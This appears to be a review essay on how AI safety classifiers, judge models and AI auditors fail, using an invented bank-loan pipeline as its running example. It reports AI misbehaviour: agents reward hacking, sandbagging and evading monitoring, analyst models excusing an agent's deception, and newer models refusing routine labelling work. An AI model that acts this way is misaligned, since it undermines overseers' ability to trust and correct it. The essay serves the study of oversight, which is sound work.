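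A checker trained to follow written policies may also have learned what violations usually look like, and make little use of the rules it is given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by deleting the one rule that a text violated and keeping the rest, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard, a specialist fine-tuned to apply supplied policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. The 64% is weak evidence because, without reasoning, Qwen3-4B flagged few violations to begin with. With reasoning, it was about as good as DynaGuard at finding violations under the full policy, so the gap between 82% and 36% is stronger evidence of the problem.

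Changing the order of the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that fine-tuning weakened its ability to reason about policies. To show that, they would need to compare DynaGuard with the model it was trained from, which they don't do.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image checkers under one of five policies each and tested them under all five. One checker, trained on a policy at the extreme end of the range, ended up answering "safe" every time and scored 0% on the other four policies.

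### Damage to earlier safety training

Companies train general models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this tendency even when the examples are harmless. Researchers had reported the effect by 2023. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes 2024 work in which training on school mathematics problems compromised a Llama model's safety, and other work that found lists, bullet points and mathematical formats especially damaging. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the rate of compliance with harmful requests sometimes rises and then levels off after as few as 100 fine-tuning examples.

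In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in three safety classifiers. They trained each on 2,000 ordinary instructions and replies, then gave it 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for refusal words. The refusal rate fell from 85% to zero for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for Llama Guard.

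These figures are weak evidence about checking. Llama Guard outputs a label, so a search for refusals can miss a correct verdict. Granite Guardian's output matched neither the signs of refusal nor those of compliance in any of the 20 cases, and the measured distance between its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero. This looks more like a broken model than a permissive one. In a pipeline, the effect would depend on the surrounding program, which might treat an unreadable verdict as a pass.

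A more surprising kind of damage is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes behaviour in unrelated areas. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers discovered it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code. When they presented the same code as security course material, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the apparent purpose of the examples mattered as well as their content.

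Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even with the smallest possible adapters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it brittle. Models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but most of that recovery came from a difference in response length. The persona paper reports a promising preventive method, which is to identify a pattern of internal activity linked to the misbehaviour and remove it throughout training. This cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

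Training a loan judge on officers' careless or prejudiced verdicts could change its behavior beyond loans. These experiments used models that write replies, so they give a bank a reason to test for such changes but don't show how likely they are in a checker.

### False alarms by group

A classifier can learn to treat a group's name or way of writing as a sign of harm. If most of the training posts that contain the word "gay" are abusive, the classifier learns to treat the word as evidence of abuse. Similarly, if most of the letters that officers failed happened to concern applicants on disability benefits, a loan judge trained on their decisions might hold back sound letters to such applicants.

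*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Some of the bias came from the human labels. When annotators were told a tweet's likely dialect, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

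Later audits found that commercial products treated groups unequally. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested four moderation services on comments about different groups. The largest gaps were between sexual orientations, and an older OpenAI classifier had the largest gap of all. Google's service came closest to equal treatment, but it also flagged a larger share of comments. The paper's main measure was demographic parity, which does not account for whether a comment deserves to be flagged, so a service that flagged every comment would get a perfect score.

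False-positive rates avoid this problem because they count only harmless text. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reports them for two general models that were given instructions but not fine-tuned for the task. The table gives the share of non-hateful posts that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled as hate speech with a policy alone, and with a policy and a playbook, a written guide to making the decisions.

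| Group mentioned in the post | Policy alone | With the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| African people | 60.9% | 34.8% |
| Islam | 57.9% | 21.1% |
| Gay people | 31.0% | 0% |
| Refugees | 23.5% | 0% |
| Women | 13.8% | 0% |
| All eight groups tested | 40.9% | 16.8% |

With the policy alone, Gemini also wrongly flagged 81.8% of the harmless posts that mentioned Jewish people. The samples are tiny (81.8% is probably 9 of 11 posts), so the order of the groups is unreliable. The overall drop in false alarms, from 56 to 23 among 137 posts, is more convincing. The same playbook cut the overall rate for another model, GLM-5.2, from 54.7% to 26.3%. Both models also became better at identifying hate speech overall. A bank could therefore try rewriting its instructions before it trains a specialist, and an auditor could read the new instructions.

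General models can also overreact to identity terms when answering users. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos.

Fine-tuning can reduce or worsen such gaps, depending on the training examples. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, which are trained to produce scores that guide the training of other models, were about 4% less accurate on text in African American Language. By contrast, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that training an emotion classifier on a wider range of dialects made it fairer to their speakers without adding major errors elsewhere.

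### Preference leakage

Specialist models often learn from text that another model wrote, and this can bias the judge that later evaluates them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) defines this bias as a judge inflating a "student" model's score because the student's training data came from that judge or a related model. This differs from self-preference because the judge did not write the text it is scoring.

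The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another without fine-tuning. For each student, they compared its win rate under its own teacher, W_own, with its win rate under the other student's teacher, W_other:

(W_own − average) / average, where average = (W_own + W_other) / 2

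The leakage score is the mean of this value for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. Each would then favour the other's student as much as its own, and their score would be near zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the judges are unbiased.

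The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, close relatives of the teachers, judged instead, and to 2.8% with more distant relatives. The score was 5.2% for students that had learned only from a teacher's choices between answers, so most of the leakage seems to come from imitating the teacher's text. Mixing in other data reduced the score in proportion, with no safe threshold.

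The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up some of their teachers' habits. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair of teachers from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on subjective questions. It was also higher when the judge's stated reasons concerned fairness than when they concerned completeness, which is a problem for a judge meant to assess fairness. The best remedy Li and colleagues tried was calibration on held-out cases, which reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Prompting the judge to avoid bias did not help.

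### How specialists lose their independence

Suppose the bank trains all its models from one base and later retrains them on the letters it has sent.

```
                 ┌─ trained on past letters ───────→ generator
One base model ──┼─ trained on officers' verdicts ─→ judge
                 └─ trained on released letters ───→ approver

generator → judge → approver → released letters
    ↑         ↑         ↑             │
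    └─────────┴─────────┴─────────────┘
            next round of training
```

The three specialists inherit the base model's gaps, such as failing to count a courier's deposits as income, and each needs its own examples to correct them.

The return arrow, which feeds released letters back into training, can then entrench such a mistake. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 letters and 100 are faulty, including 20 that wrongly refuse self-employed applicants, out of 50 letters to such applicants. The checkers catch all the faults except these 20. The 920 released letters look like better training data because only 2.2% are faulty, down from 10%. But 40% of the letters to self-employed applicants are still wrong, and all the faults left in the data are now the same mistake. After the next round of training, each specialist will be more confident in that mistake, and their agreement will seem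 to confirm it.

Li and colleagues found that a judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model. They trained one model on a judge's answers, then trained a second model only on the first one's answers. The leakage score was still 19% to 22%, close to the 23.6% for training directly on the judge's answers.

Models from different companies can still share a teacher. *GSPR* reports that GuardReasoner, a safety classifier built on a Llama model, was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. If a bank used GuardReasoner to check letters written by GPT-4o, the checker would come from a different model family but would have learned to reason from the model it was checking. The same concern applies to the consortia of fine-tuned models that Bandara and colleagues built, if those models were trained on the same records.

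*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) proposes using one judge to supervise training and another to evaluate the result. This removes the direct route for leakage, but the paper concedes that both judges were probably first trained on much of the same public text. Labels from people who haven't seen the models' verdicts are a better safeguard for the retraining loop, especially on the kinds of case where all the models agree.

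### Testing a specialist before it joins a pipeline

The bank could run five tests on cases that it kept out of training, with correct verdicts from people.

1. **Compare the specialist with its base model.** Both should get the same letters and written rules. The testers should count repairs and harms separately, because a five-point gain on 400 letters could mean 20 repairs and no harms, or 60 repairs and 40 harms. They should also train the specialist several times, since its behaviour on unfamiliar cases can depend on luck.
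2. **Test it outside its domain.** A judge trained on van loans should also check mortgages, drafts from a newer generator, and sound letters that contain alarming words. The testers should reorder the rules, then delete the one that a letter violates and see whether the verdict changes.
3. **Measure errors by group.** The testers need the share of sound letters that the specialist blocks and the share of faulty letters that it passes, for each group. If it blocks about 10% of sound letters, 20 letters per group would leave a margin of about ±19 points on the difference between two groups, while 400 would reduce this to about ±4. To test for dialect bias, they can copy a method from *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image-prompt filters. Its researchers added typing errors to standard English until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was, which separates a penalty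 for dialect from a general difficulty with unusual text.
4. **Check its earlier safety training.** *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tests medical, legal and financial models on both general harmful requests and ones specific to their field. The bank should run both sets on the base model too, so that it doesn't blame fine-tuning for faults that were already there.
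5. **Measure the errors it shares with the generator.** The bank should record the base model, teacher and training data behind each specialist, then compare how many of the generator's mistakes the specialist, its base model and a checker from another family each catch. If the specialist is more accurate overall but catches fewer of the generator's mistakes, it is a worse choice for this pipeline.

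The bank would need to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the specialist or replaces the generator.

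## Experiments on tracing errors and assigning blame

Tests before launch won't catch every fault, so when a pipeline makes an error, its engineers need to find out which model to fix. This is easiest when they can compare each model's output with the right answer. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Amine Barrak made this comparison on 673 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks: PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (standardised exams).

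In the pipeline, a planner proposes an answer, an executor reads it and solves the question, and a critic reads both answers and gives the final one. Barrak tried eight ways of assigning three general models to these roles, without fine-tuning any of them. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet, which the paper calls 3.5 in one place and 4 in others.

### One question under the blame rule

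A repair occurs when a model corrects a wrong answer from the previous stage, and a harm occurs when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In an invented example, the question is how much a courier deposits in total at $600 a week for 26 weeks. The options are A ($1,560), B ($14,400), C ($15,600) and D ($31,200).

Suppose the planner picks D, the executor corrects this to C, and the critic changes it to B. The executor has made a repair and the critic has done harm. Because the final answer is wrong, a program assigns the blame. It blames the critic if the executor was right and the critic was wrong, as happened here. Otherwise, it blames the executor if the planner was right and the executor was wrong. In all remaining cases it blames the planner.

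| Planner | Executor | Critic | Repairs and harms | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | C | Executor repairs | Nobody |
| D | C | B | Executor repairs, critic harms | Critic |
| C | D | D | Executor harms | Executor |
| D | D | D | None | Planner |
| D | A | B | None | Planner |

In the last row, all three models make different mistakes, but the planner still gets all the blame. The Shapley method would divide the blame among them.

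### Gains that came before any checking

Barrak compared two versions of each pipeline. In the simple version, each model receives the question and the previous answer. The "accountable" version adds defined roles, a structured format for handing over answers and a record of every stage. It was more accurate than the simple version in 17 of the 24 comparisons, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two. The largest gain was 36 points, for three copies of Claude on PythonIO (from 61.4% to 97.6%). The largest loss was 2.3 points, on AGIEval.

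Barrak concludes that accountability prevents the failures of simple pipelines, but recording answers and assigning blame afterwards can't change those answers, so the gains must come from the new prompts and format. On PythonIO, much of the improvement appeared before any model had checked another's work. Claude got 53.5% right alone and 96.1% as a planner. Perhaps the planner's prompt was clearer, or its answers were easier for the scoring program to read. The later stages added only about 1.5 points in the all-Claude pipeline. They added more for GPT-4o on AGIEval, where it got 59.5% right as a planner and a pipeline of three copies got 77.2%.

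From these results, Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. This combination never beat Gemini working alone.

| Benchmark | Gemini alone | Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | Three copies of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 92.4% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| PythonIO | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| LogiQA | 84.5% | 83.8% | 85.2% |

Using three copies of Gemini raised the number of correct answers by three on AGIEval and two on LogiQA. Barrak puts the cost of the accountable pipelines at two to three times that of single models. The slower pipelines took 20 to 25 seconds per question. Barrak describes this as eight to ten times slower, but the comparison is with lightweight setups that took about two seconds. Gemini alone took 11 to 15 seconds.

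The LogiQA accuracy of the pipeline with Gemini in the first two roles and GPT-4o as critic is uncertain, because the text gives 85.51% and the table gives 82.28%. The text is probably right, since 242 correct answers out of 283 is 85.51%, while no whole number of correct answers gives 82.28%. If so, this pipeline was the best on LogiQA by one question.

### Repairs per question and repairs per mistake

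As executor, Claude fixed about half of the mistakes it received. The paper reports its repair rate as 10.01%, but that figure is not the share of received mistakes it fixed.

The repair rate is a share of all questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly. Claude was the executor in three pipelines that each answered 263 AGIEval questions, for a total of 789, and 79 repairs out of 789 is 10.01%. Barrak describes the rates as aggregated across all experiments, but they match only the AGIEval results. On that benchmark, the planners made 377 mistakes. Converting the published rates into counts gives 179 repairs and 30 harms by the later models, which leaves 228 wrong answers, the same number the accuracy table implies.

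A model that receives few mistakes has a low repair rate by this measure, however good it is at repairs. The next table instead divides each executor's repairs by the number of mistakes it received. The results are estimates based on the assumption that each planner made the same number of mistakes in every pipeline it started.

| Executor | Published repair rate | Repairs | Mistakes received (estimate) | Share repaired |
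|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.01% | 79 | 161 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 12 | 142 | 8% |
| Gemini | 1.27% | 10 | 74 | 14% |

The order of GPT-4o and Gemini reverses. Gemini's task was also harder, because in two of its three pipelines it checked another copy of itself, which would tend to fail on the same questions.

In total, the executors corrected 101 of 377 mistakes and the critics corrected 78 of the 287 that reached them, about 27% in both cases. They changed about 1% of the correct answers they received to wrong ones. Checking therefore helped on AGIEval overall, mostly in pipelines that began with a weak planner.

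### A critic that misses the mistake

Barrak also concludes that planners matter most, because most failures start with them. Of the 228 final failures on AGIEval, the rule assigns at least 198 to planners, 19 to critics and at most 11 to executors. The rule itself helps produce this result, because it puts all the blame for an uncorrected planner mistake on the planner and none on a critic whose only job was to find it.

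In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use almost the opposite rule. If a later model is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they blame that model, because the system could still have recovered until then. If Barrak's critics were supposed to catch mistakes, they would be blamed for all 228 failures, 209 that they missed and 19 that they caused. The same records can make either the planners or the critics look like the main problem, depending on the rule.

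A better test is to change the planner and measure the effect on final accuracy. Two of Barrak's pipelines use the same three models in opposite orders. As planners, GPT-4o was wrong on 40% of AGIEval questions and Gemini on 7%. The pipeline that began with GPT-4o and ended with Gemini reached 90.9% accuracy, and the reverse order reached 92.4%, a difference of four questions. The two orders tied on PythonIO and differed by nine questions on LogiQA. A good planner helped, but strong models in the later roles made up for most of a weak planner's mistakes.

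### Finding the failing step without an answer key

Barrak's rule can't run in a live system, because it needs the correct answer to every question. Barrak suggests substitutes such as software tests or a verifier model, but a verifier can make the same mistakes as the models it checks.

Other researchers have asked whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and name the model responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 such logs from 127 systems. They looked for the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the logs, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

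GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, was then scored on how often it matched the experts. It identified the responsible model best when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy compared with about 21% for random guessing. It found the exact step best when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Results on these logs have since improved greatly. The long logs in the table come from one hand-built system and can exceed 100 steps, while the short ones come from automatically generated systems and have at most ten.

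| Method | Long logs: right model | Long logs: right step | Short logs: right model | Short logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| GraphTracer, fine-tuned for this task | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
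| Claude Opus 5 with a prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method for finding the step that caused a failure. EMFA works backwards from the final failure to see which earlier steps supplied the information, and separately looks for loops in which models repeat themselves without progress. GPT-4o then judges whether correcting each of up to four candidate steps would have made the task succeed. EMFA found the failing step more often than the fine-tuned GraphTracer did, even though it uses GPT-4o without fine-tuning for this task. EMFA also has rules for borderline cases, such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the model that carried it out, and some of its advantage may come from sharing the labellers' conventions.

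The Opus 5 row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's percentages are consistent with a subset of 28 long and 63 short logs, so the 35.7% for long logs has a margin of error of about ±18 points. GPT-5.6 Terra found slightly more of the failing steps in short logs (52.4%), and Opus 4.8 found slightly more in long ones (39.3%). A newer general model with a simple prompt seems to do about as well as an elaborate method built around an older model, but it still picks the wrong step about half the time in short logs and more often in long ones.

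Individual answers at this level of accuracy are a weak basis for replacing a model or rewriting its prompt, but totals over many failures are more useful. In the long logs that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three of their methods correctly identified the web-browsing model as the most frequent source of failures, even though they were often wrong about single cases.

### Planted errors are easier to find

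Training can produce much higher scores when the errors are artificial. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical classifier, not a language model, to rank the steps in a log by the words and letter sequences they contain. It found the exact step at fault in 90.9% of 6,257 failures that researchers had created by inserting errors, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures.

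Part of this drop may be because there were few natural failures to learn from, but planted errors also seem to leave a recognisable pattern. The classifier still found 86.8% of the planted errors when the content words were masked and the task description was removed. Its advantage also shrank on systems it had not seen in training, where it was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 49.4% for always picking the last step.

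The classifier may be more useful for making a shortlist of possible failing steps. On another set of 126 natural failures, its first choice was right 37.5% of the time, and the failing step was among its top three choices 77.8% of the time. A keyword search had the failing step in its top three 65.9% of the time, so an engineer could get much of this benefit without the classifier.

### What the trace needs to contain

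The logs from Zhang and colleagues record what each model wrote, but not everything it read. According to Chen and colleagues, this makes it impossible to assign blame reliably in at least 21% of the cases. If a loan judge doesn't account for the courier's deposits, for example, a log of outputs won't show whether the judge overlooked them or never received them.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each model's instructions and inputs. General models that had not been fine-tuned for the task were given these records and the correct answers. They identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the failing step in 30.3%. When the models saw only outputs, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspect step to see whether a change would fix the result raised the figure for steps to 33.3%. A bank should therefore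 store every model's exact input and keep old versions of its pipeline runnable.

Some of the remaining errors may be answers that some experts would accept. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 logs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that a system should have searched the web first, while another might accept its decision to start by writing code. The paper argues that tests with a single correct label make models look worse than they are. It also reports that several answers sampled from a model matched the range of expert opinion well.

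Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which left more room for disagreement than choosing one would. But the objection is sound, and it affects more than test scores. If qualified people can't agree on which step failed, a program that always names a single step will suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. A ranked list of possible steps, with reasons, would reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

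All of these studies also start from a task that visibly failed. The salary advice for Daniel and Danielle has no failing step, so to trace that kind of unfairness, engineers would need the name-swapping replays that Morla and colleagues proposed.

### Stated reasons and what drove the answer

Even when investigators find the right step, the reasons recorded there may not explain it. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who observed that models asked to reason step by step sometimes kept their biases and gave explanations that hid them. A person could read such a trace, or one from the models that Wu and colleagues secretly instructed to favour one sex, and find nothing wrong with it.

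Zheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence of a gap between what a model writes and the information inside it, which they call a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They recorded the numbers inside small models while the models read failure logs, then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that scores each step from those numbers. When they asked Qwen 2.5 7B for the failing step in the short logs, the best of three prompts got 14.3% right, compared with 47.6% for the probe.

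The probe result alone does not justify that name, because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the model was not, so the labels could explain some of the gap. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues found parts of the model that tended to focus on the failing step and connected them to the parts that wrote the answer. This raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%. They used labels to choose the parts, but the model needed none when it answered. This partly answers the objection, because the model apparently had useful information that had not reached its output.

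The seven models in these experiments were small and did badly on the task to begin with. The results show that an output can leave out information that affects how well the model could have answered, but not that the reasons a model gives are false. A bank therefore can't assume that a checker's written comments contain everything relevant it detected.

### Audits that a program can run

Leng and colleagues made a model's reasoning easier to check by changing its format. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to write each step like a line of code, with a name, inputs and outputs. Short programs can then test the reasoning. For example, if a model lists six rules but evaluates only five, a program can find the omission by counting.

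They tested this on medical calculations in which the model had to apply a set of rules to a patient's notes. The table shows how often the final answer was right for traces that passed each audit and for traces that failed it.

| Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Patient data collected for all rules | 13.4% | 22% | 47% |
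| Results of the rules added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |

A failed audit is a useful warning, but passing is only weak evidence that the answer is right, since over half of the traces that passed still led to wrong answers. The researchers also had to write the audits by hand for each task.

On calculations that used a formula instead of rules, a program found errors in the written arithmetic in 49% of traces, yet the final answers were right in 84% of those traces and 83% of the others. The errors may have been small enough for the final answers to fall within the accepted margin. Or the model may not have gotten its answers from the arithmetic it wrote down, in which case the traces did not faithfully show how it reached them.

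The structured format didn't make the model less accurate. The version of Qwen trained to use it averaged 59.9% across ten benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for another copy fine-tuned by a similar procedure to reason in ordinary prose. A bank could train its judge to name each rule, the figure it relied on and the result. A program could then check for skipped rules and for figures that don't appear in the file, but it would not detect a judge that had already decided to refuse and then filled in the steps.

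### TRUST

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending a model's reasoning to many independent auditors instead of relying on a single checker. The system breaks the reasoning into a graph of linked steps. Programs check the arithmetic, language models check simpler reasoning, and people check the hardest parts. The auditors vote without seeing one another's votes, and a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter) stores the results. Each auditor sees only some of the steps, which prevents outsiders from copying the full reasoning of a company's model.

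Huang and colleagues report that TRUST detects flaws in the reasoning of several general models and resists dishonest auditors better than a centralised system does. They also claim that it guarantees correct results with up to 30% malicious participants, but this depends on how often honest auditors are wrong. In their example, 10% of human auditors are malicious and the honest ones err 30% of the time, so a human vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A majority of five such auditors would be right about 73% of the time. If 30% of the human auditors were malicious, each vote would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and adding more people would make the majority less reliable. The system therefore depends heavily on programs and language models. In the example, Huang and colleagues assume that the programs are never wrong and that the language models are wrong 5% of the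 time.

The calculation also assumes that auditors make mistakes independently. Language models often don't. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were worth about two independent votes. If most of the models auditing a step share a blind spot, the system will permanently record their mistake as a verified result.

Payments are meant to keep auditors honest. In the example, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and may lose 8 for an incorrect one, so an honest auditor gains 3 units per step on average and a malicious one loses 4. But the payments require a way to know which votes were correct. If the majority decides, the only auditor to notice a shared mistake will lose money for reporting it.

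Splitting up the trace can also hide an omission that matters to someone like the courier. Suppose the refusal rests on three steps: the courier has no employer, the bank's policy requires proof of income, and the file contains no payslip. Three auditors could each check one step and correctly approve it. The reasoning would still be wrong because it leaves out the courier's steady deposits, which an auditor would need the whole file to notice.

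## AI reviewers in real use and the people who answer for them

Organisations already use language models to read the records that other models leave, because people can't read them all. A well-documented case is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days in July and August. They investigated how a large group of AI agents had behaved in a security incident.

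### METR's AI analysts

The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares their combined length to about 10,000 novels. The investigators had AI analysts do most of the reading. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model directed by prompts, and some managed large hierarchies of other analysts. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

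METR describes three limits of this approach, the first of which is error. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice such mistakes and expect that others remain.

The second limit is bias. The investigators often had to rely on summaries of transcripts they had no time to read in depth, and GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. In one case, an analyst described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents under investigation had approved the act.

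Adding a checker made this account worse, because the second analyst accepted an excuse the agents had given. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under review, so favouritism towards related models may have contributed, but METR did not test for it.

The third limit is that the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception by their own analysts. They noticed none, but were not confident they would have detected it.

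Their findings are more reliable where they could compare the analysts' work with known facts. They tested a method for reconstructing event times by comparing its results with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To estimate how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They had no known facts against which to check judgements about what an agent intended.

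Albergotti concludes that using AI to keep other AI in check fell short in this test, and quotes the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

### A test against human labels

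METR's investigation can't show how often AI reviewers are wrong, because nobody had labelled the transcripts beforehand. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured this on older transcripts that METR (2025) had published with labels. The collection contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them.

The labels cover two main kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means getting a good score by ignoring or bypassing a task's rules. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than the model could. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging, so it told a model to underperform and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the recorded reasoning.

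Hall and Thompson used five general models as judges: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They gave the models a prompt close to METR's original one and did not fine-tune them. To compare the judges, they set the threshold so that one harmless transcript in 20 was flagged, a false-positive rate of 5%. At that setting, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. METR's best judges had caught 80% to 90% of misconduct a year earlier.

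The judges still missed about a fifth of the sandbagging. METR's earlier results suggest why sandbagging is harder to catch than reward hacking. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's output, such as its code, while sandbagging may show only in its reasoning. Letting the judges read that reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. A judge that reads only the courier's refusal letter is likewise less able to detect any fault that doesn't show in the letter.

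Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have worked, but they kept the prompt so that their results would be comparable with METR's. If a bank upgrades its judge, the new model might refuse work that the old one did, and the surrounding program might treat the refusal as a pass.

The detection rates may also be too optimistic. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging is probably undetectable from a transcript. It considers a good score on this collection neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

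AI reviewers are improving quickly in some areas. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The share of errors found by the best model rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. That figure is for cases with a single error and does not count false alarms, which they measured separately with an older model.

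### The base rate

Even a good detection rate can produce mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose 10,000 transcripts include 100 cases of misconduct (1%), and a judge catches 80% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts. It flags

0.80 × 100 = 80 real cases

0.05 × 9,900 = 495 harmless ones

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about 14%. The judge also misses 20 cases.

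The result depends heavily on how common misconduct is. The next table applies the same judge to 10,000 transcripts at four rates.

| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Real cases flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 62% | 4,960 | 190 | 96% |

The last row has the same mix as the transcripts people reviewed for METR, where 1,676 of 2,690 contained some labelled behaviour. METR says this share is not a meaningful estimate of how often such behaviour occurs. The 2% row is closer to ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2%. A judge whose flags are nearly always right on a test set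 could therefore have three out of four flags wrong in real use.

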